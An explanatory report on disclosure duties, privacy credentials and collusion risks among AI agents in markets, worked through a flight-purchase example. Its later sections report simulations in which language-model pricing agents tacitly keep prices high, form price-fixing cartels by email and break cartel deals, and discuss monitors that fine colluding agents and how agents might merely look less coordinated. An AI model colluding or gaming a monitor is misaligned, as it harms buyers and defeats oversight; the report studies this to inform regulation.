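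The European Law Institute is an independent body that proposes legal reforms. Its *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* concludes that a seller must give consumers all the information the law requires, even if only a digital assistant reads it. The seller's duty doesn't depend on what the buyer already knows. However, if the assistant finds a missing fact by itself, its user's claim for compensation could be weaker, because the seller's omission would no longer have caused the loss. Regulators could still punish the seller for the omission.

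The institute followed this with model rules in 2025. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), the rules address suppliers' conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about trading partners they know to be problematic. Under these duties, the supplier informs the consumer, which would help the traveller avoid a bad airline but would not give the airline any information about the agent. The rules have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them.

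Businesses can also fill the gap by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides terms that let two companies list which automated systems they may use with each other. Each company promises that its system is on the list and that its settings match the agreed purposes. If a company uses a different system, the contract can treat this as a breach, or make the company bear the results and compensate the other side. Neither company has to disclose its settings, but each has a claim if the other's promise is false. These terms suit an airline and a travel agency that trade every day better than they suit strangers making a single sale.

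### What the £200 limit is worth

None of these rules requires an agent to reveal its principal's price limit. Requiring that would be a serious step, as the flight sale shows. If the traveller and the airline evenly split the £50 between their limits, the price is £175 and each side gains £25.

Now suppose the traveller's agent must reveal its £200 limit, while the airline keeps its £150 limit secret and can make a final offer. The airline offers to sell at £199. The traveller can accept and gain £1, or refuse and gain nothing. The sale still produces £50 of benefit, but the disclosure duty moves £24 of it from the traveller to the airline. If the airline had to reveal its limit and the traveller could make the final offer, the price would fall towards £150.

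The seller's ability to make a final offer matters as much as the disclosure. If both sides know each other's limits and neither can credibly refuse to bargain further, £175 is still a plausible result. Competition also protects the traveller. If two airlines really compete and one would sell the same journey for £155, the other can't charge much more, whatever it knows about the traveller.

Keeping limits secret also has a drawback, because some worthwhile sales fail. Suppose the airline knows only that each traveller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between £150 and £210, and it must quote one fixed price. Its expected gain is highest at £180. Half the travellers then refuse, although nearly all of them would have paid more than the £150 the airline needs. Averaged over all travellers, the airline gains £15 and the traveller £7.50.

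If every agent revealed its limit, the airline could charge each traveller that amount and every sale would go through. The average total gain would rise from £22.50 to £30, and the airline would get all of it. A consumer agency would therefore have good reason to oppose the disclosure duty, even though an economist who cared only about the total would favour it.

Better bargaining software can't remove this conflict completely. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if each side's limit is private, and neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. Each side always has some reason to misstate its limit, and sometimes both misstate their limits so much that a worthwhile sale falls through.

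### When parties disclose without a legal duty

The law may not need to compel disclosure of some other facts. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers may reveal even unflattering facts about quality because buyers draw conclusions from silence.

Suppose five companies offer booking agents with quality scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Buyers will pay £1 for each point of quality they expect. Each company knows its own score and can prove it for free, but can't fake a higher one.

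If all five keep quiet, buyers expect the average score and pay £60. The companies scoring 80 and 100 can earn more by proving their scores. Buyers then know that the silent companies scored 20, 40 and 60, so they pay those companies £40. The company scoring 60 now gains by disclosing, which lowers the average of the remaining two to 30. The company scoring 40 discloses next. Only the company scoring 20 stays silent, and buyers can work out its score anyway. Economists call this unravelling.

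Disclosure can stop early if it costs money. Suppose proving a score requires a £25 test. The company with a score of 100 still discloses. So does the company with 80, because it would receive £80 − £25 = £55 by taking the test, compared with £50, the average for the four companies below the top, if it stayed silent. But the company with 60 would receive £35 after paying for the test, compared with £40 for staying silent. The bottom three therefore stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them apart.

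A legal duty would reveal those three scores at a cost of £75 in tests. More accurate prices alone would not justify that expense, because they only move money between companies and buyers. The duty would be worthwhile if it prevented enough bad bookings, or if a common test brought the cost down. The duty might also drive out the company with a score of 20, which would pay £25 for a test and then be able to charge only £20. Whether that is good depends on whether some customers want a cheap, poor agent.

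Unravelling also fails if buyers can't verify what companies tell them. All five companies would then claim a score of 100, and buyers would ignore the claims. Certificates only help if the certifier checks those claims properly. Chan and colleagues describe how a company called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. The websites with the most to hide may have had the most reason to buy one. In a market like this, the law would do more good by punishing false certificates than by requiring more disclosures.

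Buyers must also notice when a company stays silent and interpret that silence correctly. If they assumed that every silent company was average, the companies with scores of 20 and 40 could stay silent and still collect £60. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found in laboratory experiments that people were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). In 2000, Alan Mathios found a related pattern in American supermarkets. Before nutrition labels became compulsory, low-fat salad dressings carried them, but many fattier ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share after the law changed.

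AI agents could be better than people at being suspicious of missing information, because a developer can instruct them to assume the worst about any fact left out. But agents in Microsoft's simulated market preferred the first offers they received, which does not suggest much suspicion. A disclosure duty would most protect the principals of careless agents.

A company may also say nothing because it has no information to disclose. A provider that has never tested its agent for bias towards particular airlines can truthfully say that it knows of none. Buyers cannot tell this provider from one that ran the test and hid the result. A duty to disclose test results would not help and might discourage testing, so the law would have to require testing as well.

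Unravelling could also harm the traveller. If agents could prove their principals' price limits, travellers with low limits would do so to get lower fares, and the airline would infer that the silent travellers could pay more. Travellers with slightly higher limits would then disclose theirs too, until the airline knew almost everyone's limit without any law requiring it. A signed mandate doesn't fully prove a traveller's limit, because someone willing to pay £200 can sign a £160 limit and replace it later if no airline accepts. Better proof of what customers can afford, such as access to their bank balances, would make the danger more serious, and the law might then have to stop sellers from asking for it.

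### Disclosure that depends on the other side

An agent could choose to reveal a fact only if the other side behaves in a certain way. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied this idea in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022). In their model, players can bind themselves to rules that depend on the other player's rules, including rules about when to reveal private information.

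For the flight, both agents could adopt the rule "I will reveal my limit if you have committed to reveal yours and to accept the midpoint." If the traveller would pay at most £200 and the airline would accept no less than £150, they settle at £175. If the traveller's limit were £160, they would settle at £155 instead of risking a failed sale. An airline that wanted to learn the traveller's £200 limit and then demand £199 could not adopt the rule, so it would not learn the limit.

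DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, commitments of this kind can support efficient outcomes without a mediator. They also described how computer programs could implement these commitments. Their result does not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's, because DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that players can truthfully reveal their private information and see each other's commitments.

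Both assumptions are hard for commercial agents to meet. A traveller who falsely reported a limit of £170 would pay £160 instead of £175, and the airline could not prove the lie. Agents also run on private servers, where counterparties can't inspect their code, and instructions control a language model's behaviour less strictly than code controls a program's. Conditional disclosure seems more practical for facts that someone else can vouch for, such as a company's accreditation or insurance.

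The law could apply the same principle without requiring the software. It could require an agent to disclose details about its principal only to a platform that has published its rules for agents and promised not to use those details to set prices. This would make the two-way transparency described above partly self-enforcing, because a platform that kept its practices secret would lose its right to the agent's information.

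### Proving a fact without showing the details

Selective disclosure lets an agent prove one fact and keep the rest hidden. Ordinary documents often reveal more than the other side needs. For example, a bank statement used to show that a customer can pay also shows where the customer shops.

One common method uses the hashes and signatures that payment protocols already rely on. Suppose a bank issues the traveller a credential containing their name, address, age and account status. The bank adds a different long random number to each fact, hashes each combination, and signs the list of four hashes. The agent shows the airline the signed list, along with the account status and its random number. The airline hashes these two together, finds the result on the list and checks the bank's signature. This confirms that the bank vouched for the account, but the airline cannot read the other three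 facts.

The random numbers prevent guessing. Without them, the airline could hash every age from 18 to 100 and see which result appeared on the list.

This method can only reveal or hide whole facts. To prove that a limit is at least £180 without revealing that it is £200, the agent needs either a separate statement from the bank or a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets the airline check that the claim is true without learning the exact limit. Even a perfect proof can leak the limit if the airline can ask repeatedly. The airline could ask about £200 first, then about a higher or lower amount depending on each answer, and find any whole-pound limit between £150 and £250 in at most seven questions. The agent should therefore answer only once, for a price the airline has already signed.

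Credentials can also reveal a customer's movements. If the agent shows the same signed list to ten airlines, they can compare copies and recognise the same traveller, even without a name. Banks can reduce this risk by issuing a batch of credentials and having the agent use each one only once.

European governments are building some of the necessary infrastructure. The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets, and a proposed version for businesses, could hold credentials that verify an agent's identity and authority. An airline could then rely on a government-backed system instead of each developer's own statement. But an issuer can vouch only for what it knows, so a bank could confirm an account balance but not an agent's purpose.

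Selective disclosure also lets an agent leave out bad news. It could prove that it passed a safety test in March and omit that it failed one in June. A counterparty that cares about the June result has to ask for it and treat a refusal as a warning. As proofs become easier to produce, more counterparties will probably ask for them. Honest travellers who decline to prove something would then look as if they had something to hide, so privacy technology could reduce privacy overall.

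### The travel rule for payments

For decades, financial regulators have required companies to pass on facts about their customers. Under the "travel rule", the sender's bank or payment firm must send the customer's details along with the money. In the United States, the rule has applied since 1996 to transfers of $3,000 or more. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, extended its version to cryptocurrency firms in 2019.

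FATF expects a firm sending a crypto transfer above $1,000 or €1,000 to provide the sender's name, account number and a further identifying detail, such as an address, and the recipient's name and account number. Countries may ask for less below that threshold. The EU has required the information for crypto transfers of any size since the end of 2024.

The firms exchange these details with each other, and the two customers need not see them. Under a similar rule for agents, the companies supplying two agents could exchange the names of the agents' principals while the agents bargain without knowing them, so neither side could use a name to set a price. A threshold would exempt small purchases like the £180 ticket, but it would also tempt people to split large purchases into small ones, which an agent can do with almost no effort compared with a person.

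Adoption was slow at first. In 2022, three years after FATF extended the rule, 29 of the 98 jurisdictions that answered its survey had passed the necessary laws, and only 11 had begun enforcing them. By 2025, 85 of 117 had passed laws, excluding jurisdictions that prohibited crypto firms or planned to. The two surveys covered different groups of countries, so the percentages (30% and 73%) are only roughly comparable. They also don't show whether the rule reduced money laundering, since they measure only legislation.

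The gaps caused what FATF calls the "sunrise issue". A firm in a country with the rule has to send customer details to a firm abroad that may have no legal duty to receive them, no compatible system and weak data protection. The firm loses business if it refuses the transfer and puts the customer's privacy at risk if it sends the details. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority told firms in 2023 that they should collect, verify and store the information before making the transfer, even if the foreign firm could not receive it. When an incoming transfer had missing details, firms had to weigh the risk before releasing the money to the customer.

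A British airline could take a similar approach to agents from countries with no disclosure law. It could sell a cheap, fully paid ticket to an agent with incomplete identity details, but ask for more details before holding thirty seats on credit. This lets honest foreign customers keep buying, but it relies on sellers to judge the risk, and sellers that want the business will tend to underestimate it.

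The travel rule is weakest when no firm is on the other side of a transfer. This happens when people hold cryptocurrency in wallet software on their own computers, because no company then receives the customer details or is responsible for them. For transfers above €1,000 between a customer's account and that customer's own wallet, the EU requires the crypto firm to check that the customer controls the wallet. A marketplace could likewise ask someone running a home-built agent to prove control of it by signing a message with the agent's key. That would link the agent to an account holder, but the marketplace would still have to rely on what the account holder says the agent was instructed to do.

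## When shared information helps agents keep prices high

Information shared between airlines can raise the fare for every traveller, whereas information shared between a traveller and an airline mostly affects how the two of them split the gain from a sale. Suppose three airlines all charge £200 for a seat that costs them £150. Any of them could win customers from the other two by charging £199, but the sooner its rivals would notice and cut their own fares, the less it can expect to gain. A rule that makes sellers' prices easy to observe can therefore help keep those prices high.

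Collusion means sellers keeping prices above the competitive level, whether by agreement or learned behaviour. When Reid and colleagues say that agents collude, they are describing a pattern of behaviour and its effects and make no claim about intent.

### How quickly rivals have to notice

Suppose n equal sellers offer the same product at the same high price and together earn a profit of Π per period, which could be a day or a month. Each earns Π/n. The discount factor d is what £1 of profit in the next period is worth now, so d = 0.9 means it is worth 90p. A seller that keeps to the high price can expect profits worth

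(Π/n)(1 + d + d² + …) = (Π/n) / (1 − d).

A seller that undercuts by a penny takes the whole market and earns about Π per period for k periods, until its rivals notice. Suppose they then cut their prices to cost for good, so that nobody earns anything. Undercutting is worth

Π(1 + d + … + d^(k−1)) = Π(1 − d^k) / (1 − d).

Keeping to the high price is at least as profitable if 1/n ≥ 1 − d^k, which rearranges to

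d^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If three airlines each earn £100 per period and d = 0.9, keeping the fare high is worth £1,000 to each. Undercutting is worth £813 if rivals notice after three periods and £1,032 if they notice after four. The airlines can therefore sustain high fares with a three-period lag (0.729 is above 0.667) but not with a four-period lag (0.656 is below it). With ten airlines, rivals would have to notice after a single period for high fares to last.

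The calculation assumes that the sellers are identical, that any of them could serve the whole market, and that they never mistake a month of low demand for a rival's price cut. A milder punishment would make undercutting more tempting, while customer loyalty to particular airlines would make it less tempting, because a small price cut would win fewer customers. The condition shows that high prices can last once sellers have reached them, but not that sellers will reach them.

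### Two markets that published their prices

Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete used to post list prices and then give individual customers large secret discounts. In October 1993 the country's Competition Council decided to publish what particular firms actually charged, hoping that builders would shop around. It collected invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions and published figures for each, usually about three months late. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices of the two grades covered rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%.

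The details fit the theory well, especially around Aarhus. The first figures came out on 8 April 1994, and between April and July prices at four plants in and around the city rose by 20–25%. The variation in their prices around the average fell from up to 30% early on to only 2–4% by the end, and the largest discounts disappeared. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where plants were too far apart to compete much.

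Construction was also recovering that year, which could have raised prices, but Albaek and colleagues point out that concrete output stayed below its 1991 level, the industry had plenty of spare capacity, and cement became cheaper. They had no prices from before 1994 or from regions the council left out, so they could not rule out every other cause. The council stopped publishing in 1996.

The firms could have tried to exchange prices through their trade association, but Albaek and colleagues doubt this would have worked, because a firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to lie about them. The council's invoice data removed that problem. Signed checkout documents, like those in AP2, could do the same for agents by letting a seller prove to its rivals what it charged for a particular sale.

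Publishing prices had the opposite effect in the US corporate bond market. From July 2002, dealers had to report their trades to a system called TRACE, which published prices for some bonds. Hendrik Bessembinder, William Maxwell and Kumar Venkataraman (2006) studied trades by insurance companies and found that trading costs fell by about half for the bonds TRACE covered and by about a fifth for other bonds. The fall for other bonds may have happened because investors used the published prices to value similar bonds, or because costs were falling anyway.

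Before TRACE, bond investors telephoned dealers one at a time and had little idea what others had paid, so they learned a lot from it. TRACE also left out the dealers' names, which made it harder to identify and punish whoever had offered a discount. Danish builders, by contrast, typically had fewer than five plants within reach and could ask each for a quote, so the published figures were probably more useful to the plants than to the builders.

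Leaving out names is not always necessary, though. Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi found that Israeli supermarket prices fell by 4–5% after a law required chains to post them online. The chains could already check rivals' prices in stores, so the law mainly informed shoppers. For agents, it therefore matters whether buyers or rival sellers would learn more from a disclosure.

### Agents that raise prices without exchanging messages

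In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs in a simulated market could settle on high prices and punish rivals that undercut them. These programs needed long and costly training and were easy for competitors to exploit, which gave firms reasons not to use them.

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should cooperate, and it could not message the other agent.

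Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets of instructions the researchers tried. With one set, the firms' combined profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding price wars. When the researchers inserted a sentence about this into an agent's plans, the agent set higher prices, which suggests that the plans influenced its behaviour.

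Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. The problem had therefore persisted through two years of progress in AI.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the information available to agents running DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. Two agents with equal access to each other's past prices settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. When one agent had less access than the other, prices were only 7% above that level. This fits the theory that sellers must be able to see undercutting to punish it reliably.

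Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers and found prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. The detection condition concerns only whether high prices can last, so it doesn't rule out the rise from two sellers to three. Prices were 2–8% above the competitive level when a language model was paired with a simpler learning program, and 21% above it when a larger language model was paired with a smaller one. Sellers using different kinds of software may therefore compete harder, but using language models of different sizes doesn't seem to help.

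Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied the information more systematically in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When two agents saw the full history of both firms' prices, they charged close to the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the increase over the competitive level, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered prices further. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version had only five runs, and their results varied widely.

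Hiding prices worked less well when the agents differed. In another market, the cheapest seller won every customer, each unit cost 0.10, and buyers would pay at most 0.36. When a fully informed agent competed with one that saw only summaries, the price averaged 0.356 if both could see their rival's price. If the agent with summaries could not see its rival's price, the average was 0.26, still far above the competitive level of about 0.10 to 0.13. That agent could still tell from its own sales that customers were paying high prices. Each average comes from a single run.

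Bichler and colleagues also found a case where hiding prices would probably hurt buyers. Pairs of simpler learning programs reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods when they used their rivals' prices, but typically took about 600,000 when they learned only from their own results. A rule that hid prices from all software might delay competitive prices in markets that still rely on these programs.

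There is less evidence from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and others, in which pricing software raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. This fits the finding that mixed software weakens collusion, but it doesn't show how language models would price petrol.

### Agents that can exchange messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when sellers can talk to each other. Five buyers and five sellers, all AI agents, traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, which put the competitive price at $90. The researchers ran ten sessions with messaging between sellers and ten without.

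The experiment is better evidence that the agents tried to collude than that they succeeded. With messages, the sellers asked for higher prices, and their asking prices moved closer together. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the confidence intervals overlap. The sellers' average total profit was lower with messages, perhaps because their higher asking prices led to fewer sales.

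Newer models collude more readily in some simulations. Andon Labs, a company that tests how agents run simulated businesses, lets competing agents email each other. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and the share of those emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

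Members of a cartel may still cheat. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that three competing vending businesses charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Vending Times reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the same test, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also finished with the most money on average.

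Sol's one-cent cut is an example of the undercutting in the detection condition. Messages make it easy for sellers to agree on a high price, but they don't show whether each seller is keeping to it. A protocol that gave every seller an immediate, verified feed of its rivals' prices would reveal any undercutting and make the cartel more stable.

### What the law covers

Competition law in the United States and the European Union is strictest about agreements between competitors. Tacit collusion, in which sellers follow one another's prices without any agreement, is often legal. Petit and Henry explain in *Why the EU Merger Regulation Should Not Enjoy a Monopoly* that tacit collusion can closely resemble a cartel even though each firm is only responding to features of the market, including how visible prices are. If people had sent the vending agents' emails, a court would probably have found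 an agreement. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment never communicated, so a court would have much less evidence of one.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it difficult to sustain, but that AI agents don't have this difficulty. It proposes requiring certification before such agents make market decisions. It considers the objection that the experiments use simplified markets, and that collusion may be harder with many firms or fast-changing conditions. The results with four and five sellers partly support this objection. But many local markets have only two or three sellers, and a government newsletter was apparently enough to help the Danish concrete firms keep prices high.

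The law is clearer when competitors share software that uses their private data. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords gave confidential rental data to its software, which recommended rents. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' private data when recommending a rent, but would let the company train its models on such data if it was at least 12 months old.

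Since January 2026, a California law has also prohibited using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, or coercing someone into adopting the prices it recommends. The law covers tools that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. If an approved marketplace offered all its sellers a pricing assistant, the law might cover it. But sellers would not break the law merely by using the same AI model.

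The Justice Department, like the FTC, seems unwilling to let companies blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a department official, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But if a law required sellers to publish their prices, sellers could use that information to keep prices high and still truthfully say that they were obeying the law and had made no agreement with each other.

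### Which facts should reach rivals

A disclosure rule for agents can avoid much of this danger by giving each party different information. An airline can learn who a traveller's agent represents and what it may buy without learning other airlines' fares. A monitor can receive full transaction records immediately, as long as it does not share them with sellers. Travellers can see the fares they are offered without competing airlines seeing every discount.

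An airline could send an agent posing as a traveller to request a quote from a rival every minute, and so detect price changes almost immediately. If agents had to name their principals, the rival could recognise these requests and refuse them. This would do little to hide fares that anyone can see on a website, but it would be more useful for negotiated prices, such as those in supply contracts.

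Sellers' pricing strategies should also stay private. If an airline's agent published a rule to match any price cut within a minute, its rivals would know before trying that undercutting it was pointless. Conditional commitments, which could help the traveller and the airline reach a fair price, could also help two airlines keep fares high, if each committed to a high fare on condition that the other did the same.

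Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms give pricing agents delayed, averaged or summarised market data. Their experiments tested summaries but not delays, and the Danish figures were already about three months old. The detection condition gives some idea of how long a delay might need to be. Suppose interest is 10% a year and each year there is a 30% chance that something, such as a new competitor, ends the high prices anyway. The yearly discount factor is then 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64. Three sellers could keep prices high with a three-month delay, because 0.64^0.25 is about 0.89, but not with a one-year delay. Without the 30% risk, they could keep prices high even with a four-year delay.

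These figures assume that sellers learn about undercutting only from the published data. If they notice sooner because they are losing customers, a longer delay in publishing does not help. Delays are more useful where sales are large and irregular, since a seller that loses one big order can't easily tell whether a rival undercut it.

Published averages need to cover enough sellers. With only two sellers, each can work out the other's price from the average and its own price. With three, the average hides who cut their price but can still reveal that somebody did, which is enough to start a price war. In a market that small, a platform could publish no average and let buyers' agents request individual quotes instead.

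## Monitoring agents' transactions

Hiding airlines' fares from their rivals makes collusion harder to sustain, but also harder for outsiders to notice. A monitor's ability to detect collusion depends on who records the sales, what they record, and whether anyone can combine the records.

### From a £180 sale to an inquiry

Suppose the traveller's agent buys the £180 ticket through a large marketplace. The agent's provider can log the most about the agent because it runs the agent on its computers. Its logs can include the traveller's instructions, each search, the fares the agent passed over and whatever the model wrote about its choice. The marketplace can log every message between the two agents, as well as other airlines' dealings with other customers, but it can't see what the traveller's agent did elsewhere. A regulator has records only if it requires companies to send them.

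The signed receipts establish the price and terms, but not the search that led to the sale. Warner's June draft would cover some of that search by requiring agents to keep "real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and show them to the user on request. The airline would have no right to see them. If the traveller denied ordering the ticket, the airline could produce its receipts, but it might need a court order to learn what the traveller had told the agent to do.

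The draft does not define "action". Buying a ticket is clearly an action, but rejecting a cheaper one may not be. A traveller who wants to know why the agent paid £195 for a flight with a ten-hour layover needs to see whether a £160 direct flight appeared in its search results. The FTC could require logs to include the options an agent considered.

The draft also sets no minimum time for keeping records. Users can have them deleted, and providers cannot keep user data for advertising, profiling or other secondary commercial purposes. These privacy rules are sensible, but they might lead a cautious provider to delete its logs early. A traveller will probably notice a wrong date on a booking within weeks, but might need a year of purchases to see that an agent favours one airline. The record-keeping duty achieves little when someone runs an agent at home, because the same person keeps the records,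 reads them and can delete them.

Several events could trigger an FTC inquiry. Users, large platforms and agents could file complaints. An ordinary airline is not on the draft's list of complainants, though it could still write to the FTC. Large platforms would have to report suspected breaches of their security standards to the FTC and explain any decision to deny an agent access under those standards. The FTC would also assess compliance regularly. During an investigation, it could use its existing powers to demand the provider's logs.

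When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. Good logs would make those users easier to count, so a provider that expected to be fined would have a reason to keep poor logs. Failing to keep records would itself break the rules, but the FTC might find it hard to prove that a log was incomplete.

### What a single log misses

Suppose three airlines' pricing agents keep fares at £200 after fuel becomes cheaper. Each airline's log records a reasonable decision not to cut its fare because its rivals had not cut theirs. Someone with all three logs might see that the airlines had matched every price cut of the past year within a minute, and that no cut had lasted. That would justify an inquiry, but it would not prove collusion, because companies with similar costs and customers often change their prices together.

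Errors can also pass from one company to another. Suppose the traveller's agent asks a flight specialist's agent for a ticket on 4/5, meaning 4 May. The specialist's agent reads this as 5 April, buys the ticket and passes the April date to a hotel agent. The hotel agent's log shows a valid request and a booking that matches it. To find out where the date changed, an investigator needs all three logs and a way to tell that they concern the same trip.

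Pooled records could also reveal that one person is behind many agents. If 25 agents from different providers each reserve two seats on a flight, each provider sees only two reserved seats. A monitor with all the providers' records could see that the agents act for the same principal, if the records identify principals consistently.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has faced a similar problem. Anyone who trades two million shares or $20 million worth in a day must register with the SEC as a large trader, and brokers must look out for large traders who have not registered. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) cites an objection that a broker can't know what its customers trade through other brokers.

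The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database of orders for US shares and stock options, gives regulators a wider view. An order may pass through several brokers before it reaches an exchange, and each company reports its own step with an identifying number. The CAT's operator links these numbers and gives the whole chain a single number, so investigators can follow the order from the first instruction to the final trade or cancellation. A shared number for the traveller's trip would similarly help an investigator find the misread date.

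An older system, still in use, covers only completed trades. Regulators need the CAT's records of cancelled orders to investigate spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders it plans to cancel. A monitor that recorded only agents' completed purchases would likewise miss someone who kept reserving fifty seats and letting the reservations lapse.

Monitors also need to know the order of events. If one airline raises its fare and another follows a fifth of a second later, a clock that is off by one second could make the second airline appear to have acted first. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that an SEC proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time.

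The SEC adopted the rule requiring the CAT in 2012, and the exchanges reported that it was fully working in July 2024. The plan approved in 2016 anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had estimated annual costs of $55.8 million, but the exchanges initially budgeted more than $248 million for 2025. After cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

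The cost per record is low. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million events, so storing a flight purchase with a thousand steps would cost a fraction of a cent. This excludes what companies spend preparing their reports. Agents' records would probably cost more, because a negotiation in ordinary language takes up more space than a share order. They would also be harder to compare, because two tickets for the same flight can differ in baggage, seating and refund terms, while shares in a company are mostly interchangeable.

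The original plan had the CAT collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC waived these requirements in stages from 2020 and removed them permanently in January 2026. The CAT now uses a code for each customer, which lets investigators follow someone's trading across brokers without knowing who they are. To get the name, investigators have to ask a broker.

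Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, quotes Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, who called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". He said it exposed Americans to state-sponsored hackers and warrantless government surveillance. Removing the names answers part of this criticism, but someone who knows a few of a person's transactions may be able to work out which code belongs to that person and look up the rest. The danger would be greater with shopping records, which can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a religion.

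Control of the CAT is also in dispute. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs it, as does FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers help to pay for the CAT but have no vote. Their trade association, SIFMA, blames flaws in the CAT's funding and governance for "insular decision making" and cost overruns in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. A monitor run by the largest marketplaces at agent providers' expense would probably cause similar disputes.

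On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from the 29 exchanges and associations that now run it. Congress would fund it, and companies would report largely the same data as before. The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027. With public funding, the monitor would no longer depend on money from the companies it watches, but Congress could weaken it by cutting its budget.

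### A monitor that can impose penalties

Records deter collusion only if someone acts on them. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that could issue fines. Language models ran two competing firms in a simulated market, repeatedly choosing how much of two goods to produce. Producing more of a good lowered its price. The firms could see the market's history but could not message each other. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm mostly making one good and leaving the other to its rival.

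The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three arrangements. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes with the same model running both firms and sometimes with different models. In the first arrangement, the firms had no restraints. In the second, their instructions included a ban on collusion. In the third, a program checked the market for signs of coordination and applied published penalties.

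A firm that came under suspicion received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and eventually a temporary suspension from the market. It could lower its fine by returning to competitive behaviour. The program recorded each penalty in a permanent log, with a hash of the published rules, so that an auditor could check which rules had applied.

The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing how far each firm specialised, and how far one firm dominated each good, with the levels expected from two independent competitors. The average score was 3.10 with no restraint, 3.02 with the written ban and 1.82 with the monitor. Severe collusion, a score of 4, occurred in 50% of the unrestrained runs, 44% of those with the ban and 5.6% of those with the monitor. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, average scores were higher with the ban than without it, though each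 average comes from only 15 runs.

Publishing the penalties did not stop most firms from breaking the rules. The monitor issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

The measured drop in collusion may be larger than the real one, because the monitor penalised much the same things that the score measured. Firms might have learned to appear less specialised without competing much harder. Their total profits were 16% lower than with no restraint, which is consistent with stronger competition, but the fines may explain part of the fall. The experiment did not include monitoring without penalties, so the results do not show whether monitoring alone has an effect.

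Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for when penalties should deter collusion. If colluding raises a firm's profit by G per period, the monitor catches it with probability p, and being caught costs it S, then colluding doesn't pay if

pS ≥ G.

Suppose an airline gains £10,000 a month by colluding, and the monitor catches it in one month out of four. The penalty has to be at least £40,000 to make collusion unprofitable. If better records let the monitor catch it in one month out of two, £20,000 is enough. If each penalty covers several months of collusion, it has to outweigh the gains from all of them.

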